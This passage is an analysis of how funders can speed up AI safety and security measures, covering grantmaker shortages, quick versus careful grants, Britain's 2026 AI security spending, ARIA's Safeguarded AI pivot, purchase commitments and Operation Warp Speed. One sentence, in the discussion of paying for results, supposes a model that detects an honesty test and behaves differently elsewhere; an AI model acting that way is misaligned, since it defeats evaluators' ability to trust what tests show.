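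A published limit on decision time at least lets applicants plan. The Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) invited proposals on how countries other than the United States and China could make AI safer, with about $10 million to give and a deadline of 23 October. The foundation promised a final decision within eight weeks. It assessed applications as they arrived, so early applicants didn't have to wait for the deadline, but anyone who had an idea after that date was too late to apply.

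### Whether grantmakers are the bottleneck

All these designs are meant to help a limited number of people make more decisions. Luke Muehlhauser wrote Coefficient Giving's May 2026 post about the shortage of grantmakers, and the blogger Scott Alexander doubted it.

The five organisations that Alexander said had room for another $10 million each were Palisade, Apollo and METR, which study dangerous abilities and behaviour in AI systems; MATS, which trains researchers; and Tarbell, which supports journalists. The Survival and Flourishing Fund hires people for a month or two to direct millions of dollars to organisations that seem good and short of money. He argued that if this works, Coefficient Giving could do the same and has no need to plead for staff, but if grantmaking is too hard for short-term hires, the fund is doing harm and should stop.

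Muehlhauser also pointed out that an organisation may still appear to have a funding gap after winning a large grant, because news of grants spreads slowly. He said Coefficient Giving would happily fund many of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recipients. He knew of specific reasons for doubt about some of them, and wondered whether people with more time would have made the same choice.

In 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended about $2.8 million in total for Palisade, METR, MATS and Tarbell. More than half of that was matching money, which a recipient gets only if other donors give too. If the four organisations had room for $40 million, most of that gap would have remained. Temporary grantmakers can therefore choose well and still leave their favourites short of money because their donor's budget is small.

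They also seem to work quickly. Twelve recommenders allocated $34.3 million, or about $2.9 million each. If they worked for one or two months, each moved roughly $1.4–2.9 million per month. A new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving who moves $30 million in the first year, the low end according to Muehlhauser, averages $2.5 million per month. The comparison is crude, since speculators had already screened the applications and the recommenders only had to skim each one. Still, it suggests that a funder with money left over could hire temporary staff to work through its queue.

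Muehlhauser's stronger argument was that the new staff, at least on his own team, would probably spend most of their time on strategy and active grantmaking. As far as he knew, the Survival and Flourishing Fund makes nearly all its grants in response to applications. Coefficient Giving had closed a call for proposals to free staff for active work, though he would have preferred to do both. An experienced outsider can judge in a month whether METR deserves more money, but would find it much harder to learn in that time which parts of a secure datacentre nobody is building and who could lead the work.

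The exchange shows that a shortage of staff explains only some of the gaps, but not how much money is held back for each reason. One reader suggested that Coefficient Giving tell the Survival and Flourishing Fund which reason applied to each applicant. This would take little effort, and would show other donors which applicants had gone unfunded for reasons other than a negative judgement.

The two also disagreed about who can do the job. Alexander had heard from another grantmaker that recruits needed about six years' experience, and he objected to appeals that lead thousands of people to apply for jobs they can't get. Muehlhauser replied that some posts need a specialist, but that four of his generalists had joined him during or soon after university and had directed large sums in grants within 18 months. But he could take only a limited number of beginners, because someone experienced has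 to manage them. Experienced managers are therefore scarcer than people willing to read grant applications, and a funder can't train them in a few months.

### What speed costs

A grantmaker who decides quickly will fund some weak projects that a longer investigation would have caught. The founders of Fast Grants accepted this. Many of their grants led to no useful discovery, but the founders thought that would happen under any system and doubted that more review would have changed many decisions. According to InfluenceWatch, several scientists told The Washington Post in 2020 that they doubted such hasty review could produce well-constructed studies.

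Harmful side effects are a more serious worry than waste. If a project to improve a developer's defences fails, the funder loses its money, but if the project mistakenly publishes a method of attack, or leads a developer to trust a device that doesn't work, the damage may be permanent. Grantmakers tend to discover these risks by talking to people outside the project, a step that a short investigation drops. More reviewers also help. If each reviewer independently has an even chance of noticing a hidden danger, two reviewers will both miss it 25% of the time, and four will all miss it about 6% of the time.

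Slow decisions can also do harm. One reader of Muehlhauser's post thought Coefficient Giving's grant to OpenAI looked fairly terrible in hindsight. Whether or not that judgement is fair, nobody has shown that the funder decided in a hurry. Longer investigations help only if funders use the extra weeks to ask the right question.

People who have to choose quickly also rely on reputation. The founders of Fast Grants expected scientists at famous universities to get plenty of money elsewhere, and hoped to find good work at less prestigious places. They gave no credit for prestige, yet a large share of their grants went to the top twenty institutions. Those institutions may have sent most of the best proposals, but a reviewer with only a few minutes may also trust a familiar name. The AI safety field is smaller. When Muehlhauser cited his four young recruits to show that grantmaking was open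 to beginners, a reader pointed out that all of them had gone to Harvard or Oxford.

Jason Green-Lowe, the former head of the Center for AI Policy, thinks AI safety grantmakers come from too narrow a background. In June 2025 he looked up the AI safety staff of five funders: Coefficient Giving (then called Open Philanthropy), Longview, Macroscopic, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He found essentially nobody who had made grants outside the effective altruism movement. He saw this as one reason the funders judged applications informally. For five years he had helped run competitions for homelessness funding in about 30 American counties. Applicants in those competitions knew the scoring rules beforehand and could see the results afterwards.

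Green-Lowe was not neutral, since all five funders had turned down his group, which closed for lack of money. His census relied on LinkedIn profiles and staff biographies, and he noted one exception among the staff's colleagues, someone at Longview with a decade of experience funding nuclear security. But the funders saw his draft before he published it, and he says that none of their corrections affected his main point.

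His criticism matters more as decisions get faster. While a housing charity can count how many people are still housed a year later, a grantmaker in AI policy may never learn whether a project reduced the risk of a disaster, so experience does little to correct bad habits. Written criteria would help somewhat and needn't slow decisions. Drafting them takes time only once, and unsuitable applicants can then rule themselves out, which shortens the queue. One funder told Green-Lowe that applicants would chase the targets, for example by holding pointless meetings with officials. He answered that funders can also score the quality of meetings, and can overrule the score if they explain why.

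### Three months against a higher failure rate

The earlier example of a measure due at the start of 2031, with possible need dates of 2028, 2030 and 2033, can show when a faster decision is worth a higher risk of failure. Suppose a grant made after a quick decision has a 50% chance of success and, if it succeeds, brings the measure forward by 18 months. A careful investigation raises the chance of success to 60% but takes three months longer, so success brings the measure forward by only 15 months. The table also assumes that a grantmaker can complete three quick grants, each for a similar measure, in the time that two careful ones take.

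| | Quick | Careful |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Exposure removed by a success | 0.85 years | 0.775 years |
| Expected exposure removed per grant | 0.425 years | 0.465 years |
| Grants in the same staff time | 3 | 2 |
| Expected total per grantmaker | 1.275 years | 0.93 years |

The careful decision is better per grant, since the quick one would need a success rate of about 55% to match it. A funder short of money should therefore take the extra three months. A funder with plenty of money but too few grantmakers gets more protection by making three quick grants, though it pays for more failures. The dispute between Alexander and Muehlhauser therefore affects how long an investigation should last.

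The quick policy can fall behind once harmful grants are counted. Suppose 4% of quick grants and 1% of careful ones do damage. The quick policy then stays ahead only if the average harmful grant does less damage than about three and a half extra years of exposure. That seems a safe assumption for grants to train security engineers, but it may not be for a grant to build a device that will guard a developer's most capable model.

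Timing can matter more than any of these percentages. In the example, a successful grant delayed by three months still gets the measure ready in the autumn of 2029, in time for a need date of 2030. If the quick grant had saved only 14 months, the measure would have been due in November 2029, and the delay would have pushed it into 2030. The careful grant would then add nothing to the chance of being on time, however likely it was to succeed. So before choosing how long to investigate, a funder should ask the applicant which dates a delay would make the project miss.

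A funder can often avoid the choice by paying in stages. Recruiting a team for the tamper-resistant hardware module in the earlier example takes six months. If the funder pays $300,000 after two weeks, the founder can begin recruiting while the grantmaker spends the rest of the three months checking the design and talking to developers. The project loses two weeks instead of three months, and if the checks go badly, the funder has risked $300,000 rather than the full grant. The recruits also take a risk, because they may leave secure jobs for a project that ends within months. The founder should tell them this before they resign.

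## Government programmes, company money and payment for results

Staged grants can start a team quickly, but some steps towards an agreed measure are too expensive for a foundation or outside its powers. A government, unlike a foundation, can order an intelligence agency to share what it knows about foreign hackers, or make a security standard compulsory. It can also pay for datacentres that cost tens of billions of dollars, which is why Nevo's proposed sprint towards SL5 relies on public money. A government or a large company can also promise to buy something before it exists, which gives engineers and investors a reason to build it.

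A government need not spend much to share secret knowledge with researchers. In 2024 Britain set up a Laboratory for AI Security Research with an initial £8.22 million. Its partners include universities, the signals intelligence agency GCHQ and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), according to the Cabinet Office's *UK and its allies must stay one step ahead*. A foundation could have provided the money, but it could not have brought in GCHQ as a partner.

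### Britain's package of October 2026

On 24 October 2026, a few days before its autumn Budget, the British government announced about £600 million for AI. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists £415 million for security.

| Item | New money | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | £120m | Testing new models, research, technical standards |
| AI Biosecurity Lab | £100m | Using AI to detect biological threats and speed up vaccines and treatments |
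| Other biosecurity work | £65m | Disease surveillance and countermeasures for priority pathogens |
| National Cyber Shield | £60m | AI agents for cyber defence, including a £25m fund for British innovators |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70m | Using AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure |

The last two items make up the £130 million for cyber defence. The trade body techUK counts the AI security and cyber money as new but says the Budget repackaged existing money for quantum technology (*Budget Bytes*, 2026). The NCSC had already announced the Cyber Shield in May 2026, according to ITPro's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026), and the October money pays for its first phase.

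The AI Security Institute already had £240 million from the government's June 2025 spending review (Civil Service World, *Spending Review*), so the new £120 million increases that by half. In April 2026, the government had also promised £90 million over three years for cyber resilience, through existing schemes (*Call to action for AI companies to work with UK government* (2026)). Adding these older sums to the October figures would overstate what the Budget changed.

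The Treasury did not say when it would spend any of the £415 million, although it said a smaller grant to a new AI Economics Institute would cover three years. The spending period affects any estimate of when safety measures will be ready. If the AI Security Institute spread its old and new money over three years, it would have £120 million a year, compared with £72 million a year over five. In Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026), the head of a security training company pointed out that nobody yet knows when the government will deploy the new cyber tools either.

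The Budget also provided £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents. Chaver had expected this work to stay neglected because many policymakers did not take the problem seriously, but at least one government now takes it seriously. Private funders planning similar work should first find out what the unit will cover, so that they don't pay for the same thing.

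None of the security items is set aside for protecting model weights. The Budget promised a Data Centre Covenant, a set of tests that strategic datacentres will have to meet, but the examples in Professional Security's account concern benefits to local communities and the economy. Adding security requirements while officials are still writing the tests would cost very little and would let builders know about them before construction starts. There is a gap in standards too, because the government's roadmap for independent checks on AI systems has no funding of its own, according to techUK, which is helping to deliver it.

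Foundations can contribute directly to one part of the package, the Biosecurity Lab. It will be an independent nonprofit, and the government wants it to take both philanthropic and public money, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). The government aims to let the lab hire and act like a technology company, as the AI Security Institute does. The lab still has to recruit its staff, and the government has yet to give details of its scientific advisory committee, so most of the lead time is still ahead.

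### One director and a change of plan

Public funders can also redirect money quickly during a project if they give someone the authority to do so. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body inspired by the American agency DARPA, gives each of its programmes to a director who designs it, chooses the teams and can change the plan. ARIA put £59 million behind *Safeguarded AI*, a programme to develop mathematical guarantees that an AI system will behave safely in a particular setting. Its first director was David Dalrymple, known as davidad.

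Dalrymple divided the work into three technical areas: building tools for describing a system mathematically and checking proofs about it, building AI able to use those tools, and testing the results in real industries. ARIA released money in phases so that it could learn from an early phase before paying for a larger one. In June 2025 it offered £18 million for the second phase of the second area, to a single team that would lead the machine-learning work (ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025)).

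Five months later, ARIA cancelled the second area and put more into the tools. General AI models had improved faster than expected, so ARIA judged that paying for specialised AI to use the tools no longer made sense (ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, 2025). ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* describes open-source software that large numbers of AI agents could use to produce computer-checked proofs. The programme will now apply the tools to cybersecurity first, and Dalrymple has become its technical adviser (ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*).

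Ord warned about this mistake in 2014: paying for work that other people would soon do anyway. ARIA made it too, but working in phases limited the loss. If it had committed the £18 million to a new organisation at the start, it would have had to close the organisation or let it continue with outdated work. The teams that prepared bids still lost their time. A director with wide discretion can also be wrong to change course, and it will be hard to judge whether this change was right until someone outside the programme uses the tools to secure a real system.

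Funders could use the same arrangement for the security of highly capable AI, but directors would have less freedom to change direction. A director can stop a software project in a week, but will recover very little of the money after ordering chips or starting a building.

### Shared funds and American programmes

The AI Security Institute's Alignment Project shows how a government can attract money from other funders. It began with £15 million (Greenberg, *UK AI Security Institute Launches New £15M Project*). By the end of its first round, it had awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, an average of about £450,000 each. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and recipients could also get computing power, advice from the institute's researchers and introductions to investors. The funders include AI companies, Canadian and Australian public bodies, ARIA and several philanthropies.

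One application therefore reached more than a dozen funders, which saves applicants and grantmakers time. But the fund is now closed to applications, and a similar round is unlikely in 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants. The maximum grant is also far too small to pay for a secure building or a new chip.

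American public money for AI security is also split into small amounts. DARPA and the National Science Foundation offer awards of about $1.5 million through AI Forge, an amount that suits a university research group. The billion-dollar science programme that followed IFP's X-Labs plan is large enough to build things, but it funds science in general. Nobody has yet funded Nevo's proposed national sprint.

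DARPA has also paid for results. From 2023 to 2025 it ran the AI Cyber Challenge, whose entrants built systems that find and repair flaws in software without human help. It offered $29.5 million, including $4 million for the winner. In the final, the organisers planted flaws in real open-source programs, so they knew what there was to find. The seven finalists' systems found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. The finalists then had to publish their systems for anyone to use.

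### How payment for results works

A grant pays for work before anyone knows whether it will succeed. *Pull funding*, such as a prize or a commitment to buy a product, is money promised in advance for a result. The funder describes the result, sets aside the money in a way that companies trust, and chooses an independent judge. Companies then invest at their own risk. The funder pays if one succeeds and otherwise keeps the money.

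The promise has to be large enough to make the risk worthwhile. Suppose a device would cost a company C to develop and earn M from ordinary customers, and the company has a probability p of succeeding. If the buyer promises V, the company should go ahead when

p × (M + V) ≥ C.

In an example with invented figures, a project costs $40 million, has a one-in-two chance of success and would bring in ordinary earnings of $30 million if it succeeded. The buyer would have to promise at least $50 million to persuade the company to try. The buyer has an even chance of paying, so the expected cost is $25 million. A grant of $25 million would also persuade the company. The two methods cost the same on average, but if the project fails, the funder loses the $25 million grant, whereas under the promise the company's investors bear the loss.

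The promise to pay for results also discourages people who know they will probably fail. A company that privately puts its chances of success at 20% would need a promise of $170 million, so it won't try for $50 million, though it might still apply for the grant. This deterrent is the promise's main attraction for a funder who lacks the expertise to judge proposals.

Competition makes success more likely, but it costs the buyer more. Suppose two companies each have an independent 50% chance of success, and a coin toss decides the winner if both succeed. Each then has a 37.5% chance of winning and needs a promised prize of about $77 million. The chance that at least one succeeds rises to 75%, and the buyer's expected cost rises from $25 million to about $58 million. The dollar amounts are all a little low, because investors want extra for waiting.

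A funder who cares about a need date has to reward speed as well. If the funder pays the full amount until the end of 2029 and nothing afterwards, a company that expects to be two months late has a reason to abandon the project. If the payment instead falls by, say, $2 million a month, the company always earns more by finishing sooner. For harms that build up over time, a falling payment also matches what the buyer gains from getting the measure a month earlier.

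Pull funding works poorly for new organisations because they need money for salaries long before they have anything to sell. A nonprofit with no investors can't compete for a prize, however large. Funders can both pay for early work and promise to buy the result, as the American government did with COVID-19 vaccines in Operation Warp Speed.

### The pneumococcal vaccine commitment

The best-known purchase commitment was for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. It was killing hundreds of thousands of young children a year, mostly in poor countries, and companies had little reason to build factories for customers who could not pay. In 2009 Italy, Britain, Canada, Russia, Norway and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion through an *advance market commitment*.

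The donors wanted 200 million doses a year. Each company that joined agreed to supply a fixed number a year for ten years, at no more than $3.50 a dose. In return, it received a share of the $1.5 billion equal to its share of the 200 million doses. GSK and Pfizer each first promised 30 million doses a year, or 15% of the target, so each could earn $225 million. The donors paid this money as an extra $3.50 a dose until it ran out, after about 64 million doses. A company that delivered all 300 million doses at the maximum price would receive $7 a dose for roughly the first fifth and $3.50 for the rest, an average of $4.25.

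This design paid for deliveries, so a company that developed a vaccine but did not deliver it got nothing. The lower price for the remaining doses also protected the buyers after the subsidy ended. An independent committee decided which vaccines qualified, using a published description of what a vaccine had to do.

By 2020 more than 150 million children had received the pneumococcal vaccines, which had saved an estimated 700,000 lives, according to a review that year by the economists Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder. Not all of that benefit came from the commitment, since some children would have been vaccinated anyway. The economists therefore compared the pneumococcal vaccines with the rotavirus vaccine, which arrived at about the same time without such a commitment. In the countries that qualified for help, pneumococcal vaccination caught up with the global rate almost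 five years faster than rotavirus vaccination did.

If the commitment caused all of that difference, it saved a lot of time. Nobody can be sure, because the two vaccines also differed in their suppliers and in how much donors and governments wanted them. The three economists acknowledged that they had no true control group, and they had also helped design the scheme.

Critics, including Médecins Sans Frontières, argued that the donors had overpaid. GSK and Pfizer had already developed their vaccines for rich countries, so the money did not lead to their invention. Médecins Sans Frontières campaigned for a price of $5 per child for all three doses, which cost $10.50 at $3.50 each. A third supplier, the Serum Institute of India, qualified only at the end of 2019 and charged about $2 a dose. Defenders reply that the purpose was to get factories built, and that children outside rich countries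 could not benefit from the existing vaccines unless manufacturers made enough of them.

The critics are right that the scheme is poor evidence that a purchase commitment can produce an invention, but it is more informative about the steps after invention. That is still useful for AI safety, because engineers already know how to do much of the work in SL5, and chipmakers lack a customer who will buy extra security features in large enough numbers.

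### What a funder could buy this way

A purchase commitment needs a test that a judge can run, that a seller can't easily cheat, and that measures something close to the protection people want. Some agreed measures are much closer to having such a test than others.

| Measure | What a judge could check | What the check would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting an old software library in a safer language | Whether it behaves like the old one, and whether major users have switched | Flaws that have nothing to do with memory |
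| Screening orders for synthetic DNA | Whether suppliers catch disguised test orders | Suppliers that never join, and dangers nobody has listed |
| Limiting how fast data can leave a secure network | The highest rate that testers can force through the device | Ways out that avoid the device |
| Tamper-resistant chips | Whether a specialist laboratory can extract a secret key within a set time | Methods known only to intelligence agencies |
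| A complete SL5 site | Whether government testers can steal a dummy model | Attacks the testers did not try |

Payment for results is easiest in software. The AI Cyber Challenge worked as a contest because the organisers had planted the flaws that entrants had to find. But a fixed target can soon go out of date. Less than a year after the contest's final, Claude Mythos Preview was helping defenders find thousands of flaws. Finding flaws is no longer the slow step, so buyers should pay for fixes that engineers have made and users have installed.

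Security against states is much harder to buy than a vaccine because the attackers choose their methods. A foreign agency will search any published standard for gaps, so a supplier's product can pass every listed test and still fail against a real attack. If the buyer keeps the tests secret to prevent this, suppliers don't know what they have to achieve and investors can't estimate their chance of being paid.

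Passing a test is weak evidence too. If government testers made 20 independent attempts to steal a dummy model and all of them failed, the true success rate could still be up to 14% per attempt, at the usual 95% level of confidence. Nor could anybody afford 20 realistic attempts. SL5 is meant to stop most operations with budgets of up to $1 billion, so a single full test could cost more than the device under test. A buyer would have to settle for smaller tests, which are weaker evidence that the device would stop a full-scale attack.

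Alignment has the same problem. A prize for passing an honesty test might go to a model that detects the test and behaves differently elsewhere.

A funder can still buy parts of a secure system. A laboratory can measure how much radio leakage a room's shielding blocks, or how many kilobytes a second pass through a network device. The funder can sensibly promise money for those parts and use contracts for joining them together, with government testers involved from the start. The contracts should pay for finding failures, because a supplier who gets nothing if the testers break in has a reason to choose lenient testers.

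Britain already has some of the programmes this would need. In November 2025 it committed up to £100 million to buy AI chips from British start-ups if the chips reach a set standard of performance. If the standard also covered resistance to tampering, the same money would encourage security. The government also runs a £180 million procurement programme that makes it an early customer for British AI companies, which keep the intellectual property they create. October's announcement added £60 million to this programme, and HM Treasury named AI security and assurance among its purposes. The first two contracts are for other purposes. The Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* reported on 2 December that one is for running AI across the armed forces' systems and the other is for making the state's computing cheaper. The package's one new prize, worth £15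 million, will start with health.

### Money that comes from AI companies

The richest potential funders owe their wealth to the AI companies whose products raise the safety concerns. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation said it would commit $25 billion to curing diseases and to *AI resilience*, meaning protection against harm AI could do. It did not say how it would divide the money or when it would spend it.

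So far the payments have been much smaller. In December 2025 the foundation announced $40.5 million for 208 community nonprofits, so Manifund counted nothing from it for AI safety that year. In March 2026 the foundation said it expected to spend at least $1 billion over the following year across all its causes. Manifund estimates that it will spend $250 million on AI safety in 2026. If that rate continued, about $1 billion would reach safety work before 2030, or 4% of the headline figure. The foundation will probably spend faster as it hires staff, but a funder planning around the date a safety measure is needed should count only the money it expects to arrive by then.

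The Anthropic founders' pledge to give away 80% of their wealth could also bring in very large sums. If they jointly owned a tenth of the company and it were worth $1 trillion, the pledge would come to $80 billion. Spending that over 20 years would provide $4 billion a year, four times what Coefficient Giving expected to commit in 2026. However, the founders would have to sell their shares before the money could be spent, and the shares could lose much of their value before then.

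Companies also give *model credits*, which let the recipient use their AI without paying. OpenAI has promised the AI Biosecurity Lab £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic has promised up to £100 million in credits, access to its models and technical help. Together, these gifts could make up two thirds of the £300 million behind the lab. The companies set the value of the gifts themselves, presumably at the prices customers pay. If running the models costs a company 40% of the price, a £100 million gift costs it £40 million, or less if its computers would otherwise have stood idle.

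Credits may be worth a lot to a lab that would have bought the same service anyway. But the lab can't use them to buy a freezer or hire a virologist, and they are worth less if a rival's model is better for the job. Credits also come with access to capable models that the companies restrict for safety reasons, which is hard to buy. For work on biological threats, this access may matter more than the discount.

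The main argument for accepting company money is its scale. The whole British package is worth about $800 million, and CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* points out that Anthropic alone had more than $12 billion in operating expenses the previous year. The OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion commitment is one of very few philanthropic sums that approach the cost of secure datacentres. Companies can also use a finished measure in their own systems, a step at which many outside projects fail. Another argument is that people who profit from a risk ought, in fairness, to pay for reducing it.

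### Whether such funders are independent

People who depend on a company's money may avoid harming the company. A 1% fall in OpenAI's share price would cost the OpenAI Foundation $2.2 billion, based on Ransohoff's estimate of its stake. That is almost nine times what Manifund expected the foundation to give to AI safety in 2026. A grantee could cause such a fall by publishing evidence of a danger in OpenAI's products. The foundation's staff might fund the work anyway, but applicants could still decide, without being told, to propose work less likely to hurt OpenAI.

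Public bodies also have this problem. The AI Security Institute tests leading models before their release (AI Security Institute). OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business help to fund its Alignment Project. The two activities are separate, and the companies' money supports outside researchers, not the testers' salaries. Still, officials who need the companies' money for one programme and their voluntary cooperation for another have two reasons to stay on good terms with them.

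People move between the two sides as well. When Britain announced the Biosecurity Lab, Matt Clifford praised the government's foresight on behalf of Anthropic, one of the lab's backers. Reid (2026) noted in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* that he had earlier been the Prime Minister's AI adviser. There is no sign that this affected the decision. Because few people understand both government and AI companies, such moves are useful, but it is also hard to find anyone with no connection to either side.

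Independence from companies matters more for some measures than for others. A company has no obvious reason to want a weak vaccine or a poorly secured building, so its money can do a lot of good in biosecurity and physical security. But it has a clear interest in the results of safety tests, the wording of regulations, and any finding that it should delay a product. Organisations that do this kind of work need to get most of their income from other sources.

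Company funding can also skew which measures get built. Suppose informed people agree on ten measures, five of which would slow the companies down. If company money pays only for the other five, each grant may be excellent, but the work as a whole will still favour measures that suit the companies. Independent foundations can correct this by spending their smaller budgets on the measures that companies don't fund.

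Several arrangements would weaken a donor's influence while still letting recipients take the money. A company can give cash to a pooled fund whose independent reviewers choose the projects. A foundation can sell shares early and hold other investments, which also protects its budget if the AI industry has a bad year. Recipients can insist on several years' payment in advance and on the right to publish without the donor's approval. A lab that relies on credits can take them from competing companies, as the AI Biosecurity Lab is doing, and keep enough cash to buy the service elsewhere if one company withdraws.

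## Whether money shortens the wait

A funder can pay for years of good work without making a measure ready any sooner. The best evidence that money can shorten the wait comes from the development of COVID-19 vaccines.

### What Operation Warp Speed paid for

Vaccines usually take about ten years to develop, and before 2020 the record was roughly four. Scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus in January 2020. On 15 May the American government announced Operation Warp Speed, a partnership with vaccine companies, and on 11 December its regulators authorised their first vaccine against the virus.

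Much of the speed came from overlapping steps that companies normally take one after another. *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, describes companies that combined clinical trial phases or ran them at the same time, ran some phases alongside animal studies, and began large-scale manufacturing before the trials had ended. GAO found that development otherwise followed traditional practices.

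A company doesn't normally make millions of doses of a vaccine that may not work, so the US government took on much of the risk. It put almost $1 billion into developing and testing Moderna's vaccine, then ordered 100 million doses for about $1.5 billion while the main trial was still running. It promised Pfizer $1.95 billion for another 100 million doses, payable only if regulators authorised the vaccine. It backed six vaccines, two from each of three technologies. Two of the six never received American authorisation, and a third received it only in 2022.

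Backing several candidates at once saves time, though some of the money is wasted. Suppose each of six designs has an independent one-in-three chance of working and takes a year to test. A funder who tests one at a time has a 33% chance of success in the first year, while one who tests all six at once has a 91% chance. The six vaccines' real chances were less independent, because they all targeted the same protein on the virus's surface.

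Funders could overlap steps in AI security too. The tamper-resistant hardware module from the earlier example takes 48 months, including nine months for testers to attack the prototypes and then six for certification. If the certifiers worked alongside the testers, the module would be ready six months sooner, in mid-2030 instead of at the start of 2031. If the testers found a flaw that required a new design, the funder would have wasted the certifiers' fees.

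### How much of the speed was due to money

Pfizer took no American government money to develop its vaccine, yet regulators authorised it a week before Moderna's. A company that large could evidently pay for its own trials. But Pfizer had a guaranteed customer, so its success doesn't show what would have happened without the government programme. Moderna had never brought a product to market and would have struggled to pay for a trial with 30,000 volunteers. The programme probably mattered more to Moderna, and most groups working on AI security are far smaller than Moderna was.

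Some of the speed was luck. A vaccine trial can't end until enough volunteers have caught the disease, and infections were rising fast in the autumn of 2020. If infections had been lower, the trials would have taken longer with the same spending.

Manufacturing fell behind schedule even with almost unlimited money. The programme aimed for 300 million doses by January 2021, but by the end of that month the companies had released only about 64 million.

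Operation Warp Speed also depended on research that was years old. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman published a way to alter messenger RNA, the genetic material in the Moderna and Pfizer vaccines, so that the body tolerates it better. In 2017 scientists working on MERS, a related coronavirus, published a way to hold the virus's surface protein in the shape a vaccine needs to imitate. Moderna could therefore design its vaccine within days of seeing the new virus's genome, and it gave the first volunteer a dose two months before the programme existed. The programme sped up testing and production, but nobody knows whether the same money could have produced the earlier discoveries in seven months.

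The comparison is encouraging for AI security where the remaining work is engineering, as it is for most of SL5, but much less so for open research problems such as detecting data that an attacker has designed to corrupt a model. The government could also put vaccine makers' orders for supplies ahead of other customers' orders, which no foundation can do.

### The price of changing direction

Operation Warp Speed could turn to companies that already worked on vaccines, whereas a funder of AI security often has to persuade people to leave other work. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) also tries to redirect researchers, using calls for proposals on particular diseases, methods or groups of patients. LSE's *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019) notes that science agencies had long assumed that researchers would change direction for this kind of funding, although it was unclear whether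 they did or what it cost.

In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), the economist Kyle Myers estimated how much extra grant money makes up for an unfamiliar subject when scientists decide whether to apply. He studied 453 NIH calls from 2006 to 2009, which typically offered $2–3 million, measured how similar each call was to the work scientists had already published, and looked at who applied. Scientists have more reason to apply if the subject is familiar, the grant is large and few rivals are likely to compete. Myers based his estimate on a statistical model of that choice, which included each applicant's guess about what the others would do.

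According to the abstract of an early version of the paper, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), moving a scientist one standard deviation away from their usual subject, "a qualitatively small difference", takes four times the funds, or an extra $1 million a year. These figures imply baseline funding of about $330,000 a year per scientist. A budget of $10 million a year would then support about 30 scientists who stay on their usual subjects, or seven or eight who move that far.

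Targeted grants can still be good value. In the published version of the paper, Myers found that they attract more productive scientists, which may outweigh the extra cost.

Myers studied academic scientists, not security engineers, and he measured what they applied to work on rather than how soon they finished. An engineer at a cloud company may find it easier to switch to new work than a professor with a laboratory, or harder if a grant can't match the company's pay. NIH applicants also had to factor in the risk of rejection. A funder who finds one suitable person and makes a firm offer removes that risk, so active grantmaking may persuade people to switch for less money.

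The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* found that scientists responded much more to calls close to their existing work. This is probably the most useful finding for funders. Someone who designs tamper-resistant hardware for banks would need to learn little to design it for model weights, and should cost less to recruit and become useful sooner than a gifted newcomer. This also means a funder can't quickly create specialists where no neighbouring field exists.

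### The successes that AI safety funders claim

Coefficient Giving has funded AI safety for about ten years. Its 2025 appeal for more donors lists what it considers successes. The table gives six of these, each with the question a funder would have to answer to know whether the grant saved time.

| Grantee | Result that Coefficient Giving reports | What is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford researchers who built Cybench, a test of hacking ability | Evaluators use it on frontier models before release | When someone else would have built a similar test |
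| Epoch AI | Governments and newspapers cite its data on AI progress | Whether anyone acted sooner because of the data |
| Redwood Research | Britain's AI Security Institute now does similar work | How soon others would have started it |
| RAND | Research on how to secure model weights | How much later the security levels would have appeared |
| MATS | 80% of its alumni go on to work in AI safety and security | How many would have done so anyway |
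| BlueDot Impact | Its courses have trained more than 4,500 people | What those people did that they would not have done |

The appeal doesn't estimate what would have happened without the grants, and it leaves out grants that failed. These omissions are unsurprising, since the appeal was meant to attract people who could give at least $250,000 a year, but they make its list of grants weak evidence about whether money shortens the wait.

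The MATS figure can be much larger than the programme's actual effect, because people who apply for training in AI safety already want to work in the field. If 50 of every 100 alumni would have got there without help, the programme is responsible for 30 of them, not 80. It may also have helped some of the other 50 start a year earlier, but nobody has measured that benefit.

Of the funded work, the RAND research is the most likely to have sped up an agreed measure. The SL5 Task Force, the developers' policies and Nevo's proposed sprint all use RAND's security levels. If the funding led to those levels being defined a year earlier, the Task Force may have started nearly a year earlier too. But this will have saved little time if the Task Force later has to wait two years for chips that it could not have ordered before 2027.

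Coefficient Giving also admits that it was slow to respond as improving AI models made technical safety research more valuable, and says it was catching up in 2025. It was glad that a smaller funder, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, had been supporting such work in the meantime. Other donors sometimes provide money when the largest one doesn't, but the episode suggests that a large funder's hesitation still delays the field, since a small fund could not have covered everything.

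### Why more money eventually stops helping

In the module example, the engineers spend 12 months on design and nine on prototypes. If money could speed up only those two stages, doing them twice as fast would cut the whole project from 48 months to 37.5. Doing them four times as fast would save only about five more months. Even if they took no time, recruiting, testing, certification and installation would still take 27 months. A funder who has already paid for faster design should look next at these other stages, some of which may need an earlier start or a rule change more than money.

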